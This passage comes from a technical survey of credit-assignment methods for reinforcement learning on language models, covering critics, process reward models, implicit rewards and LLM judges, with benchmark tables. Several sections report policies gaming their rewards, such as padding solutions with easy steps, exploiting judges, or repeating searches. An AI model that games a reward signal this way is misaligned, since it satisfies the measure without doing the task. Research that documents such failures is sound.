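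Self-distillation was meant to remove the dependence on a stronger model, but several of the fixes use one to write hints or critiques. Kimi-K2.6 wrote the hints for H²SD, and a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques for Kara and Ersoy's 1.7-billion-parameter student. Radevski and colleagues suggest that their student benefited from the larger model's more advanced reasoning even when its answers were wrong. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from what the stronger model wrote rather than from better credit for the student's own steps.

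## Critics and process reward models trained to supply credit

Sampling fresh continuations from every step takes a lot of computation. Critics and PRMs are trained on past attempts and can predict the result of those continuations in a single pass. They need extra memory, and their predictions can go wrong when the policy starts to write text unlike their training data.

| Auxiliary model | Learns from | Outputs | Weakness as the policy changes |
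|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | Step labels collected before training | Chance that each step is correct | The labels describe an older policy's mistakes |
| Critic for tokens | Final rewards of the latest rollouts | Value at every token | It lags behind the policy |
| Critic for turns | Rewards and its own later predictions | Value of each turn | Errors spread from one prediction to the next |
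| Critic that sees the answer | Better and worse attempts, with the reference solution | Advantage of each turn | It knows only the old policy's attempts |
| Implicit PRM, updated during training | Final rewards of the latest rollouts | Reward for every token | It lags behind the policy |

The extra model's memory use depends mainly on whether it keeps learning alongside the policy. A frozen model needs about 2 bytes per parameter, while one in training also needs room for gradients and optimiser data, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. With 32 billion parameters, that is 64 gigabytes for a frozen model and 512 for one in training, although software can move idle models out of GPU memory.

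An ordinary PRM learns from solutions in which someone has marked the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual objective. If the third step is the first error, and cₜ is the predicted chance that step t is correct, training maximises c₁ × c₂ × (1 − c₃). The objective omits later steps because it is often unclear what "correct" means after an error. The PRM therefore learns nothing about repairs, and if reinforcement learning teaches the policy to correct its own mistakes, the PRM has to score corrections without ever having had labels for them.

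### Why critics fail on long solutions

PPO uses generalised advantage estimation, a weighted sum of the changes in its critic's predictions in which λ sets how much later changes count. The actual reward R appears only in the last change, so its weight is λᵈ for a token d places before the last. At the usual λ = 0.95, that weight is 0.006 when d = 100.

The critic normally learns from the same sum, because its target for a token is the estimated advantage plus its current prediction. For tokens far from the end, it therefore learns almost entirely from its own predictions for the next few dozen tokens.

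Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that standard PPO failed to improve a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. Its solutions became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The ByteDance team traced this partly to how the critic is initialized. Developers often start it from a reward model trained to score only finished responses, which tends to give unfinished text a low score. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the text grows, and PPO treats every rise as a sign of a good decision. Early tokens get the most undeserved credit because the most rises follow them.

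The team made two repairs and named the result VC-PPO:

- **Value pretraining.** Before reinforcement learning starts, the policy stays fixed while the critic learns to predict the final rewards of its solutions.
- **Separate values of λ.** The critic learns with λ = 1, which makes its target simply R. The policy keeps a smaller λ, so its updates are less noisy.

This table gives accuracy on AIME problems with solutions of up to about 8,000 tokens:

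| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4 |

With λ = 1, the policy trains on R − V̂, so the critic serves only as a baseline. This setup did worse than GRPO. The critic beat GRPO only when its predictions also divided the credit among tokens. In the *VinePPO* experiments, however, PPO worked best with λ = 1. Pretraining may explain the difference, by making the first critic accurate enough for step-by-step changes in its predictions to be useful.

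More critic pretraining wasn't always better. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6 percent with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1 percent with 100 steps and 25.1 percent with 150. Yuan, Yue and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted at 150 steps.

VC-PPO scored 48.8 percent on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9 percent, with solutions of up to 16,000 tokens. The two scored about the same on science questions and programming, so the evidence for VC-PPO's critic comes from mathematics, which made up most of the training data.

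### VAPO

*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, keeps both repairs and adjusts the policy's λ to the solution's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l)

The weights in the sum then add up to about 5 percent of the solution's length. A 400-token solution gets λ = 0.95 and a 4,000-token one gets 0.995. The weight of R still vanishes for early tokens, although *VAPO* presents this as a remedy. At the first token of a long solution, the weight is about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, whatever the length. For a token a fifth of the way back from the end, it is still below 2 percent. A larger λ lets each token's credit include more of the critic's later predictions, but the critic still supplies almost all the credit outside the last part of the solution.

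These are scores on AIME 2024 for models that all started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model:

| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| DAPO, without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without the length adjustment | 45 |

Some of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO may not come from the critic. VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct solutions, and DAPO does not. Without this imitation training, VAPO scored 54 percent, only 4 points above DAPO. VAPO reached DAPO's score with 60 percent as many updates, but this doesn't count the time the critic adds to each update.

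Value pretraining corrects only the critic's starting point. The policy then changes with every update, so the critic's predictions always reflect slightly older behaviour. The critic still doesn't become as outdated as a frozen PRM, because it learns from each new batch.

### Critics for whole turns

An agent that takes 50 turns may write tens of thousands of tokens, but a turn-level critic predicts only about 50 values. *ArCHer* (2024) trains two language models as turn-level critics. One predicts Q, the value of a turn given the history, and the other predicts V, the value of the history alone. The Q model learns to match any immediate reward plus the V model's prediction for the next state, and the V model learns to match the average Q of the turns the policy would write. The policy then trains token by token, with the turn's estimated advantage as the reward at the end of the turn.

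Predicting Q separately helps remove luck. In the earlier package example, the install command had an advantage of +0.1, but V changed by −0.3 when the download failed. An accurate Q model averages over successful and failed downloads, so Q − V stays at +0.1 either way. But the two models learn from each other, so an error in one spreads to the other, and both have to adjust whenever the policy changes. They also take twice the memory of a single critic of the same size.

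*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) proposes AgentPRM, which trains a PRM on the results of complete attempts instead of the critic's own predictions, then trains the policy on the PRM's scores. Agents with 3 billion parameters trained this way outperformed GPT-4o on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The comparison is limited evidence about credit, because GPT-4o had no training on those tasks. The paper also proposes InversePRM, which learns step rewards from demonstrations when no outcome reward is available.

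Another PRM called AgentPRM, from a different team, scores both the promise of a step and its progress (*AgentPRM*, 2025). According to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), this AgentPRM computes its training targets with generalised advantage estimation. The targets are less noisy than they would be if computed from complete results alone, but errors in the predictions can affect them.

### A critic that sees the answer

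During training, developers often have information that the agent won't have once deployed, such as a reference solution. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives this information to the critic but not to the policy. Its tasks require the agent to work out what a user wants. In one set, the agent writes a Python function of up to 50 lines from an incomplete description. It can exchange up to ten messages with a simulated user, a language model that sees the reference code and answers questions about it. The reward is 1 if the function passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. In the other set, the agent designs a web page, and the reward measures the page's similarity to a reference page.

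Suppose the description doesn't specify what the function should do with an empty list. Half of all users want it to return 0, and half want an error. The agent is equally likely to guess 0 or to ask, and asking leads to success 90 percent of the time. A critic that knows the answer would give these advantages:

| What the user wants | Guess 0 | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| An error | −0.45 | +0.45 |
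| Average | −0.20 | +0.20 |

When the user wants 0, the critic scores the guess slightly higher than asking. Its average score over both kinds of user is still correct, because it equals the advantage given only what the agent knows. An exact critic of this kind therefore gives proper credit for asking questions. A critic trained on few tasks may instead give high scores to turns that would make sense only to someone who has seen the answer.

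SWEET-RL works in two stages:

1. The critic receives pairs of attempts at the same task and learns to give a higher total score to the better one. A turn's score is the average log-probability of its tokens under the critic, whose prompt contains the reference solution.
2. The trained critic scores individual turns, and the policy learns to prefer those with higher scores. It needs no further conversations with users.

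Zhou and colleagues use token probabilities because a language model already produces them. They found that the more usual design, a new output layer that predicts a value, generalised worse from limited data.

SWEET-RL trained its programming critic on 15,000 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B and its web design critic on 6,000. Its success and win rates were 6 percentage points higher than those of other multi-turn methods, and the 8-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded GPT-4o on these tasks. The critics would need new data once the policy began to behave very differently, because all the attempts came from the model before this training. The simulated users also knew exactly what they wanted, which many real users don't.

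### Small progress estimators

A critic can be a small network instead of a full language model. SPA-RL (2025) trains one on a language model's internal representations to predict how much each step contributes, requiring only that the predictions for an attempt add up to its final reward. SPA-RL then adds a reward for actions that the environment can execute. The method takes very little computation, but many divisions add up to the same total, so the estimates depend heavily on which patterns are easiest for the network to learn.

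*T2SPO* (2026) estimates how far the current state is from success without training a separate network. It uses TabPFN, an existing model that predicts a number for a new case from a set of solved examples, which here come from the agent's past successes. The method updates these examples as the policy improves, so the estimator can keep up without retraining. T2SPO's success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop were higher than the published GRPO results at both model sizes. However, examples taken only from successes provide little information about states from which success is impossible.

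### The log-probability ratio as a step reward

Step rewards can also come from comparing two language models. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show why. Many training methods reward a policy for good outcomes and penalise it for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, with a weight β on the penalty. For text, the best policy under this objective, π\*, gives a complete solution y a probability proportional to

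π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Adding up these probabilities over every way to finish a prefix gives the probability of the prefix itself. It is proportional to π_ref(prefix) times the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's continuations. Dividing the result for one prefix by the result for the previous one gives

β log [ π\*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ] = V\*(sₜ₊₁) − V\*(sₜ)

where V\*(s) is β times the log of that average. The log-probability ratio is therefore a change in value, and the ratios for a whole solution add up to R − V\*(s₁), just as ordinary advantages add up to R − V(s₁).

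However, V\* differs from the ordinary chance of success. It approaches the reference model's average reward when β is large and the best reward any continuation could get when β is small. The difference is large for the earlier four-step wrong solution, in which step 3 gets the average wrong and step 4 multiplies correctly. The table assumes that the values given earlier for that solution are the reference model's.

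| Step | Change in V | Log-ratio reward, β = 1 | Log-ratio reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +0.23 | +0.02 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.64 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.30 | −0.92 |

With β = 0.05, nearly all the blame goes to step 4, where success becomes impossible, rather than to the earlier mistake that made it unlikely.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) proves that, for agents, the ratio equals the best policy's advantage even when the environment's responses are random, so it excludes the luck in those responses. Anyone with access to an agent and the model it was trained from can compute the ratio without training anything else. The paper's experiments use it to choose among attempts and locate failures, not to train a policy.

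### A process reward model from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use the ratio to build what they call an implicit PRM. They take two copies of a language model, freeze one as the reference and train the other, π_φ, so that

r(y) = β log [ π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

is high for correct solutions and low for wrong ones. Training needs only the final result of each solution, but r(y) is a sum over tokens, so each token's part of it can serve as a process reward.

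The paper proves that the rewards up to any step equal an exponential average of r over the reference model's continuations. This follows from how language models assign probabilities, so it holds for any two of them. The result ensures that the step scores are consistent with the model's own score for the whole solution, but it isn't evidence that either is accurate.

In the tests, the implicit PRM chose among up to 64 solutions to MATH problems. It learned from eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, with β = 0.05. Averaged over the three models that wrote the solutions, its accuracy was 50.4 percent when trained with DPO, a loss that compares pairs of solutions, and 48.4 percent when trained to classify solutions as right or wrong. A PRM trained on step labels made from the same data by Math-Shepherd's method scored 47.8 percent and took 38.8 times as much computation as the classification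 version, mostly to generate continuations.

Adding the step labels to the implicit PRM's training didn't help. It averaged 50.1 percent with them and 50.4 percent without. Yuan, Li and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that another way of training on them might have worked.

Scoring a solution requires both models. When an 8-billion-parameter model generated the solutions, scoring took 142 percent of the generation time, compared with 71 percent for an ordinary PRM. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 22 and 11 percent. Leaving out the reference model barely changed the accuracy, but the scores are then plain log-probabilities rather than changes in V\*.

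One result casts doubt on using these rewards as credit. If the theory held exactly, π_φ would be the best policy for the reward it learned. But when the DPO version generated its own solutions, it solved only 25.8 percent of problems, down from 45.2 percent before training. Its token probabilities had become a poor guide to what to write, even though its total scores could rank other models' solutions.

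*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that implicit rewards can generalise worse to unfamiliar text than scores from a separate output layer, perhaps because implicit rewards depend more on superficial features of individual tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports the same concern and computes its rewards for whole turns instead.

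Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, object that right-or-wrong labels don't determine how a particular step affects the result. Their alternative, CRM, also learns where each incorrect solution first went wrong. It predicts the chance h that a step makes success impossible, given that success was still possible before, and rewards the step with log(1 − h). A solution's rewards add up to the log of its predicted chance of being correct. When choosing among 128 solutions per problem written by a 3-billion-parameter model, CRM picked a correct one for 56.6 percent of 500 MATH problems, compared with 54.6 percent for an ordinary PRM and 53.0 percent for an implicit PRM. But CRM's rewards are never positive, so a step that greatly improves the chance of success gets no more than one that leaves it unchanged.

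### PRIME: updating the reward model during training

Because an implicit PRM needs only final results, it can learn from the same rollouts as the policy. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, describe a method named PRIME that does this:

1. The policy, the PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one model, so every process reward is initially zero.
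2. In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a checker scores the answers. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard.
3. The PRM trains to predict which solutions were correct.
4. Each token's multiplier is the sum of its own and later process rewards plus the final reward, each measured against the other solutions to the same problem.

The test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model. After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 percent on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9 percent for the same algorithm without process rewards. It needed 40 percent as many steps to reach the same training reward. Each step took 28 percent longer (680 seconds instead of 531), almost entirely because of the PRM's updates, so PRIME reached that reward about twice as fast. It was still 3.7 points ahead after 800 steps.

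The PRM had to be updated during training. Cui and colleagues trained a PRM in advance on 500,000 additional solutions. When they froze it, its accuracy at telling right solutions from wrong ones started high but fell steadily as the policy changed. The accuracy of PRMs updated during training rose. The best results came from starting the PRM as a copy of the policy's initial model, with no advance training.

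It is less clear that better credit for individual tokens produced the gain. From any token onward, the process rewards add up to the PRM's score for the whole solution minus its score for the text so far, which acts only as a baseline. Apart from clipping, PRIME's average update is therefore the same as if each whole solution had received its final reward plus the PRM's overall score. (There is also an adjustment for length, because PRIME subtracts an average reward at every token.)

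This also explains why using the PRM's scores as rewards worked much better in the paper than using them only as a baseline. Cui and colleagues conclude from this result that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. But the two versions differ by exactly the PRM's score for the whole solution, which can help by separating solutions with the same final reward, even if the credit within each solution is inaccurate.

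### DeepSeek's objections and what developers use

DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, from January 2025, lists PRMs among the approaches that did not work. It gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training process.

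DeepSeek accepted that PRMs can help rank finished answers or guide a search, but concluded that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation.

PRIME was partly a response to the same problems. It scores tokens and learns from final results, so nobody has to define or label steps, and it retrains the PRM in every round. It deals with the objection about resources fairly well, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model, but with the one about reward hacking less fully, because the checker's reward was always part of the training signal. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained policies on reward models without checked answers, scores from earlier kinds of PRM kept rising while accuracy fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how adding up imperfect step scores can also lead to hacking, and a method named PURE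 changes that practice.

ByteDance's critics also avoid the first two objections, since they don't need step boundaries or step labels. The risk of reward hacking is lower too, because R is still the only reward and the critic only predicts it.

Developers have reported different choices. In February 2025, Cui and colleagues wrote that the leading models relied mainly on checkable outcome rewards, citing the reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. In March 2025, Yuan, Yue and colleagues reported that ByteDance had used VC-PPO to train an internal model, which scored 74 on AIME. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 still describes training with GRPO. These accounts predate the leading models of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of how developers assign credit now. Research has continued, and Zhang counts 56 credit assignment methods for language models published between January 2024 and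 July 2026, of which 31 were designed wholly or partly for agents.

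## Using an existing model to judge the steps

A general language model can judge steps without any extra training, so developers don't need step labels or a critic that has to be updated as the policy changes. However, they have to call the judge regularly, and its answers may not measure credit because nobody has fitted them to the task.

### CAPO: marking the wrong steps

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, use a judge with about 70 billion parameters to train policies with 1 to 7 billion. The judge reads a reference solution and the policy's whole solution, split into numbered steps, and lists the wrong steps in a single reply. The prompt asks it to assess each step on its own, so a correct calculation that starts from an earlier wrong number counts as correct. The reward for token t is

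Rₜ = C · r − P · eₜ

where r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and eₜ is 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step and 0 if not. With the recommended C = 2 and P = 1, tokens in a solution with the right answer get 2, or 1 if they are in a wrong step. With the wrong answer, they get 0 or −1. CAPO subtracts the mean of all token rewards in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

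Suppose a group contains a correct four-step solution and the earlier wrong one, whose third step gets the average wrong, and all the steps are equally long. CAPO gives each step of the correct solution +0.96, the wrong average −1.61, and each of the other steps in the failed solution −0.75. It penalises the error most, but it also penalises the correct count of thirteen, whose true credit is +0.3.

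Because a single critique can be mistaken, CAPO usually samples four. Under the intersection rule, a step counts as wrong only if all four critiques list it. Under the majority rule, two are enough. This table gives average accuracy in percent on mathematics benchmarks:

| Policy | GRPO | One critique | Intersection of four | Majority of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 13.4 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
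| Llama-3 3B | 21.6 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

The best voting rule varies between models, so a developer would have to try several. GRPO is also a weak baseline, because it slightly lowered the two Qwen models' scores from 29.9 and 31.3 percent before reinforcement learning. A more convincing comparison used the judge's verdict on each whole solution in the reward. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.1 percent with that reward, which suggests that the gain came from marking individual steps.

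The penalty for wrong steps must stay smaller than the reward for the answer. With C = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics and general questions was 29.4 percent at P = 1, 28.5 percent at P = 2 and 27.4 percent at P = 5. At P = 5, its solutions grew longer and the average reward per token rose, while accuracy fell. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write long, easy, correct steps.

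The normalisation helps explain why. In a group with one correct solution and two copies of the wrong one, the mean token reward is +0.5 at P = 1 but −0.17 at P = 5. Correct steps in the failed solutions have a reward of 0, which is above the mean at P = 5, so they get positive credit. The policy can then gain more credit by adding easy steps, even if it never gets the answer right.

### DM-PRM: asking whether each step made progress

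Fan and colleagues ask about progress instead of correctness. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial "decision model" that answers yes/no questions with probabilities instead of text. It receives the task and a log of the agent's actions and their results, and gives the probability pₜ that step t made progress towards completing the task. The credit is

cₜ = (pₜ − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all steps in the eight attempts at the task. The floor of 0.1 keeps tiny differences between scores from producing large credits. The algorithm adds w · cₜ to the advantage from GRPO or another method, with w = 1 on ALFWorld and 0.3 on WebShop.

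These credits are not changes in V and don't add up to R − V(s₁), so the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the credits can change what the policy finally learns.

The table gives success rates in percent with Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (copied) | 54.4 | – | 51.5 |
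| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| DM-PRM with GRPO | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| DM-PRM with GiGPO | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| DM-PRM with GraphGPO | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

Fan and colleagues reran GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO but copied the PPO scores from the GiGPO paper. That paper's GRPO scores differ from the reruns by 6.5 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop, so the copied scores are only roughly comparable. PPO is too far behind for this to change its rank, but the difference matters more for HGPO, a refinement of GiGPO, because its copied score of 92.8 percent in familiar rooms is higher than that of DM-PRM with GRPO.

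The WebShop test is also flawed because about 91 percent of its goals can occur in training, as Fan and colleagues point out. On goals kept out of training, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 69.2 to 77.0 percent, with one run of each. This gain of 7.8 points is smaller than the 13.1-point gain on the usual test.

DM-PRM can also assign credit when all eight attempts fail. In such groups at the start of ALFWorld training, steps that reached a new place or opened or handled an object made up 21 percent of all steps, but 93 percent of the 10 percent of steps with the most credit. Being able to use failed groups probably sped up training. DM-PRM combined with GRPO reached 80 percent success after 70 iterations, while GiGPO took 120 and GRPO alone did not reach 80 percent in 150.

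### When the judge favours browsing over buying

On WebShop, the formula above would train the agent to browse more and buy less. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the decision model gave the agent's purchases an average score of 0.08. Searches averaged 0.46, and all steps averaged 0.20. Subtracting the overall mean gives most purchases negative credit, although the agent can't complete the task without buying something. In a pilot run, the number of purchases in 128 attempts fell from 39 to 23 within three iterations.

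The scores were reasonable, because most of those purchases were bad. The mistake was comparing them with the scores for searches on other pages instead of the scores for the agent's other options at the same point.

Fan and colleagues solve this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. The credits for each kind then add up to zero within a group. They can still be higher for buying the right product than the wrong one, but the agent can learn when to stop searching and buy only from the outcome reward.

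The last line of the log given to the decision model also shows whether the attempt succeeded, so the model's scores are partly hindsight. The effect seems small on ALFWorld, where the outcome explained 7 percent of the variation in scores and the kind of step explained 39 percent. Exploration can still earn credit because of how the question is worded. Opening an unsearched cupboard that could hold the object counts as progress even if the cupboard is empty.

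The WebShop question relies much more on hindsight. It gives the decision model the premise that if the purchase succeeded, the agent opened the right product and chose the right options. Opening the product and buying it both scored above 0.9 in one successful attempt and below 0.1 in a failed attempt at the same task.

### CriticSearch: a judge that knows the answer

*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia up to four times. After each attempt, a frozen language model reads the whole search and the correct answer, then marks every turn "Good" or "Bad". Zhang's survey compares this judge to SWEET-RL's critic, which also has access to the answer but must be trained.

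Each good turn gets a credit of 1 divided by the number of good turns in the attempt, and each bad turn gets 0. The final multiplier is a weighted average of this credit and the GRPO advantage. Useful queries can earn credit even when the search fails, because the credits add up to 1 in any attempt with at least one good turn. But since this total is the same whether the search succeeds or fails, the credits rank turns within an attempt and don't divide its final reward.

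CriticSearch used a judge no larger than the policy. With 3 billion parameters, it gave exactly the right answer to 34.3 percent of questions, averaged over four test sets, compared with 19.4 percent for Search-R1, which trains the same base model on outcomes alone. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 38.4 and 35.5 percent. Some of the benefit came from stability, because outcome-only training collapsed after about 400 updates while CriticSearch kept improving.

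### InT: writing a better step

Negative credit makes a mistake less likely but doesn't tell the policy what to write instead. In *InT*, which also supplied the earlier figures on olympiad problems, Yang and colleagues have the policy write the replacement itself:

1. The policy compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a corrected one.
2. It continues 32 times from the corrected step. The method keeps the correction only if at least one continuation succeeds, and discards it if it contains the final answer.
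3. The policy trains to imitate the correct beginning of its solution and the corrected step, but not the continuation.
4. Ordinary GRPO training follows.

When the model also imitated the successful continuations, it solved 111 of 235 test problems at least once, compared with 202 when it imitated only the text up to the correction. Yang and colleagues think copying whole solutions leaves the policy less to explore during reinforcement learning.

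InT's 4-billion-parameter model relied heavily on the reference solution. Its corrections raised the success rate on the olympiad problems to 1.56 percent with the solution, but to only 0.171 percent without it. Removing the reference solution from CAPO's prompt lowered the 7-billion-parameter policy's mathematics score only from 33.1 to 32.4 percent. CAPO's judge was far larger than InT's model and only had to mark errors, which may explain why it relied less on the solution.

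InT's abstract reports a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, but most of it comes from ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO. The model scored 11.7 percent before training, 23.5 percent after GRPO and 25.6 percent after InT followed by GRPO. On average across the four test sets, InT adds about 3 points to GRPO. The published averages put this gain at 5.5 points because they also include the training problems.

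Yang and colleagues present InT as a way to avoid the computation needed to train a PRM, noting that one series of PRMs needed about 3 million rollouts. InT uses less computation, but its filter still required roughly 130,000 continuations (32 for each of about 4,000 problems).

### Reading credit from a reward model

Developers who train on human preferences already have a reward model, which scores complete responses. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gets token credit from this model without further training. The model reads from left to right, so it can also score a response after each token. A token's credit is the score after it minus the score before it. These credits add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, as in potential-based shaping.

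If the training algorithm adds up all later changes in score, the score so far acts only as a baseline, as in PRIME. RED can change the average update only if the algorithm gives later changes less weight, as PPO does when λ is below 1. The credit then depends on the reward model's scores for unfinished text, which it wasn't trained to score.

Li and colleagues report that RED consistently improves on PPO in question answering, and improves less on RLOO, a method without a critic. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that RED in a GRPO setup did worse than plain GRPO. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to reference ones, RED won 13.2 percent of comparisons and plain GRPO won 37.4 percent.

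Hu and colleagues' own method, DATC, starts from the reward model's gradient, which measures how small changes to its input would change the score. One backward pass gives an estimate, for every position, of how the score would change if another token stood there and the rest of the response stayed the same. Combining these estimates with the policy's probabilities gives dₜ, the predicted change in score from making the written token slightly more likely. The advantage of token t is then

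Aₜ = A · T · softmaxₜ(A · d / τ)

where A is the response's GRPO advantage, T is its number of tokens and τ controls how unevenly the method divides the credit. The softmax turns the values into positive shares that add up to 1, so the average advantage is still A.

Suppose a response has two tokens with d = +0.5 and −0.5, and τ = 1. If A = +1, the tokens get +1.46 and +0.54. If A = −1, they get −0.54 and −1.46, so the token that lowered the score gets most of the penalty. DATC can't reverse the sign of A, so a good phrase in a poor response still becomes less likely.

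The estimate also differs from a true action value because it keeps the rest of the response fixed. Changing "Yes" to "No" at the start of an answer would make the answer contradict itself, but the policy would have continued differently after "No".

With Qwen3-14B-Base, DATC won 49.6 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons, 12 points more than GRPO. With the instruction-tuned version, the gain was only 0.9 points, less than the variation between runs. Randomly shuffling the weights among the base model's tokens lowered its score to 32.6 percent, below GRPO, so the gain depended on which tokens got the larger weights.

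### Judges compared with trained models

| Method | Judge | Extra information | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO | Language model of about 70 billion parameters | Reference solution | Four critiques per solution |
| DM-PRM | Commercial decision model | Outcome | About 10 seconds and $0.12 per 128 attempts |
| CriticSearch | Language model as large as the policy | Correct answer | One critique per attempt |
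| InT | The policy itself | Reference solution | One critique and 32 continuations per failed solution |
| RED | Preference reward model | None | Very little |
| DATC | Preference reward model | None | 5.7 to 9.1 percent more GPU time |

Developers pay for a judge in every training run, but they can reuse a trained PRM as long as it stays accurate. For small runs, the judge can still be much cheaper. DM-PRM's calls cost less than $20 for an ALFWorld run of 19,200 attempts. The run also finished sooner than GRPO's because the agent learned to complete tasks in fewer steps.

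Fan and colleagues found that using Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge cost $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 items on four benchmarks for locating errors. If judging an attempt cost as much as judging an item, the ALFWorld run would cost about $200 to $520 to judge. That is affordable for one experiment, but the cost grows with the number and length of attempts.

Judges are easier to move to a new task because they need no new labels. They do need new instructions, which can contain a lot of knowledge about the task. The ALFWorld question describes in detail which moves count as useful, and rewording it lowered success in new rooms from 82.9 to 77.1 percent after 60 iterations, with one run per wording. For WebShop, Fan and colleagues chose among four wordings and used pilot runs to set the weight and the baseline. The evidence for DM-PRM is also limited to one small policy and two simulated environments.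 A developer training one of the most capable models may have no stronger model to use as a judge, so the judge would depend more on reference answers.

A judge's scores also need calibration. Subtracting the mean corrects a judge that scores every step too high by the same amount, but not one that scores searches too high relative to purchases. *VinePPO* tests critics by comparing their predicted values with the results of many continuations from the same point, and the same test could check judges. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge only to choose which part of an attempt to examine, and determines the credit from fresh continuations. A poor choice wastes samples but doesn't produce false credit. However, the method requires an environment that can restart from the chosen point.

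Policies can exploit both judges and trained PRMs. Developers can retrain a PRM on the policy's latest attempts, as PRIME does, but a frozen judge keeps making the same mistakes until someone changes its instructions. After the WebShop pilot runs, for example, Fan and colleagues added a rule to their judge's instructions that repeated searching without opening a product is not progress.

They found little sign that the ALFWorld agent was earning high scores from the judge without solving tasks. Failed attempts almost never had a higher average score than the typical success, but this check covered only the first 25 of 150 iterations. With a simpler scorer that approved any valid new action that had an effect, the agent learned to keep looking around. Its success rate after 60 iterations was 11.4 percent, compared with 37.1 percent for GRPO alone and 72.1 percent with the decision model.

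## How step scores are combined, and how models exploit them

A PRM scores each step separately, so the training algorithm needs a rule for combining those scores into a reward for the whole solution. The rule determines how much one bad step lowers the reward and how much an extra step changes it. The table assumes a PRM that estimates the chance that each step is correct. It compares the earlier wrong solution, whose third step gets the average wrong, with a correct two-step solution and a copy of that solution that restates the problem twice.

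| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, four steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Correct, two steps | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Correct, with two restatements | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

With the sum, the wrong solution scores higher than the short correct one, because a bad step lowers the total by 0.8 and each additional good step adds 0.9. With the minimum, the score is that of the worst step, so the restatements don't change it. A bad step also greatly reduces the product, but each restatement lowers it by another 10%, so the product favours short solutions.

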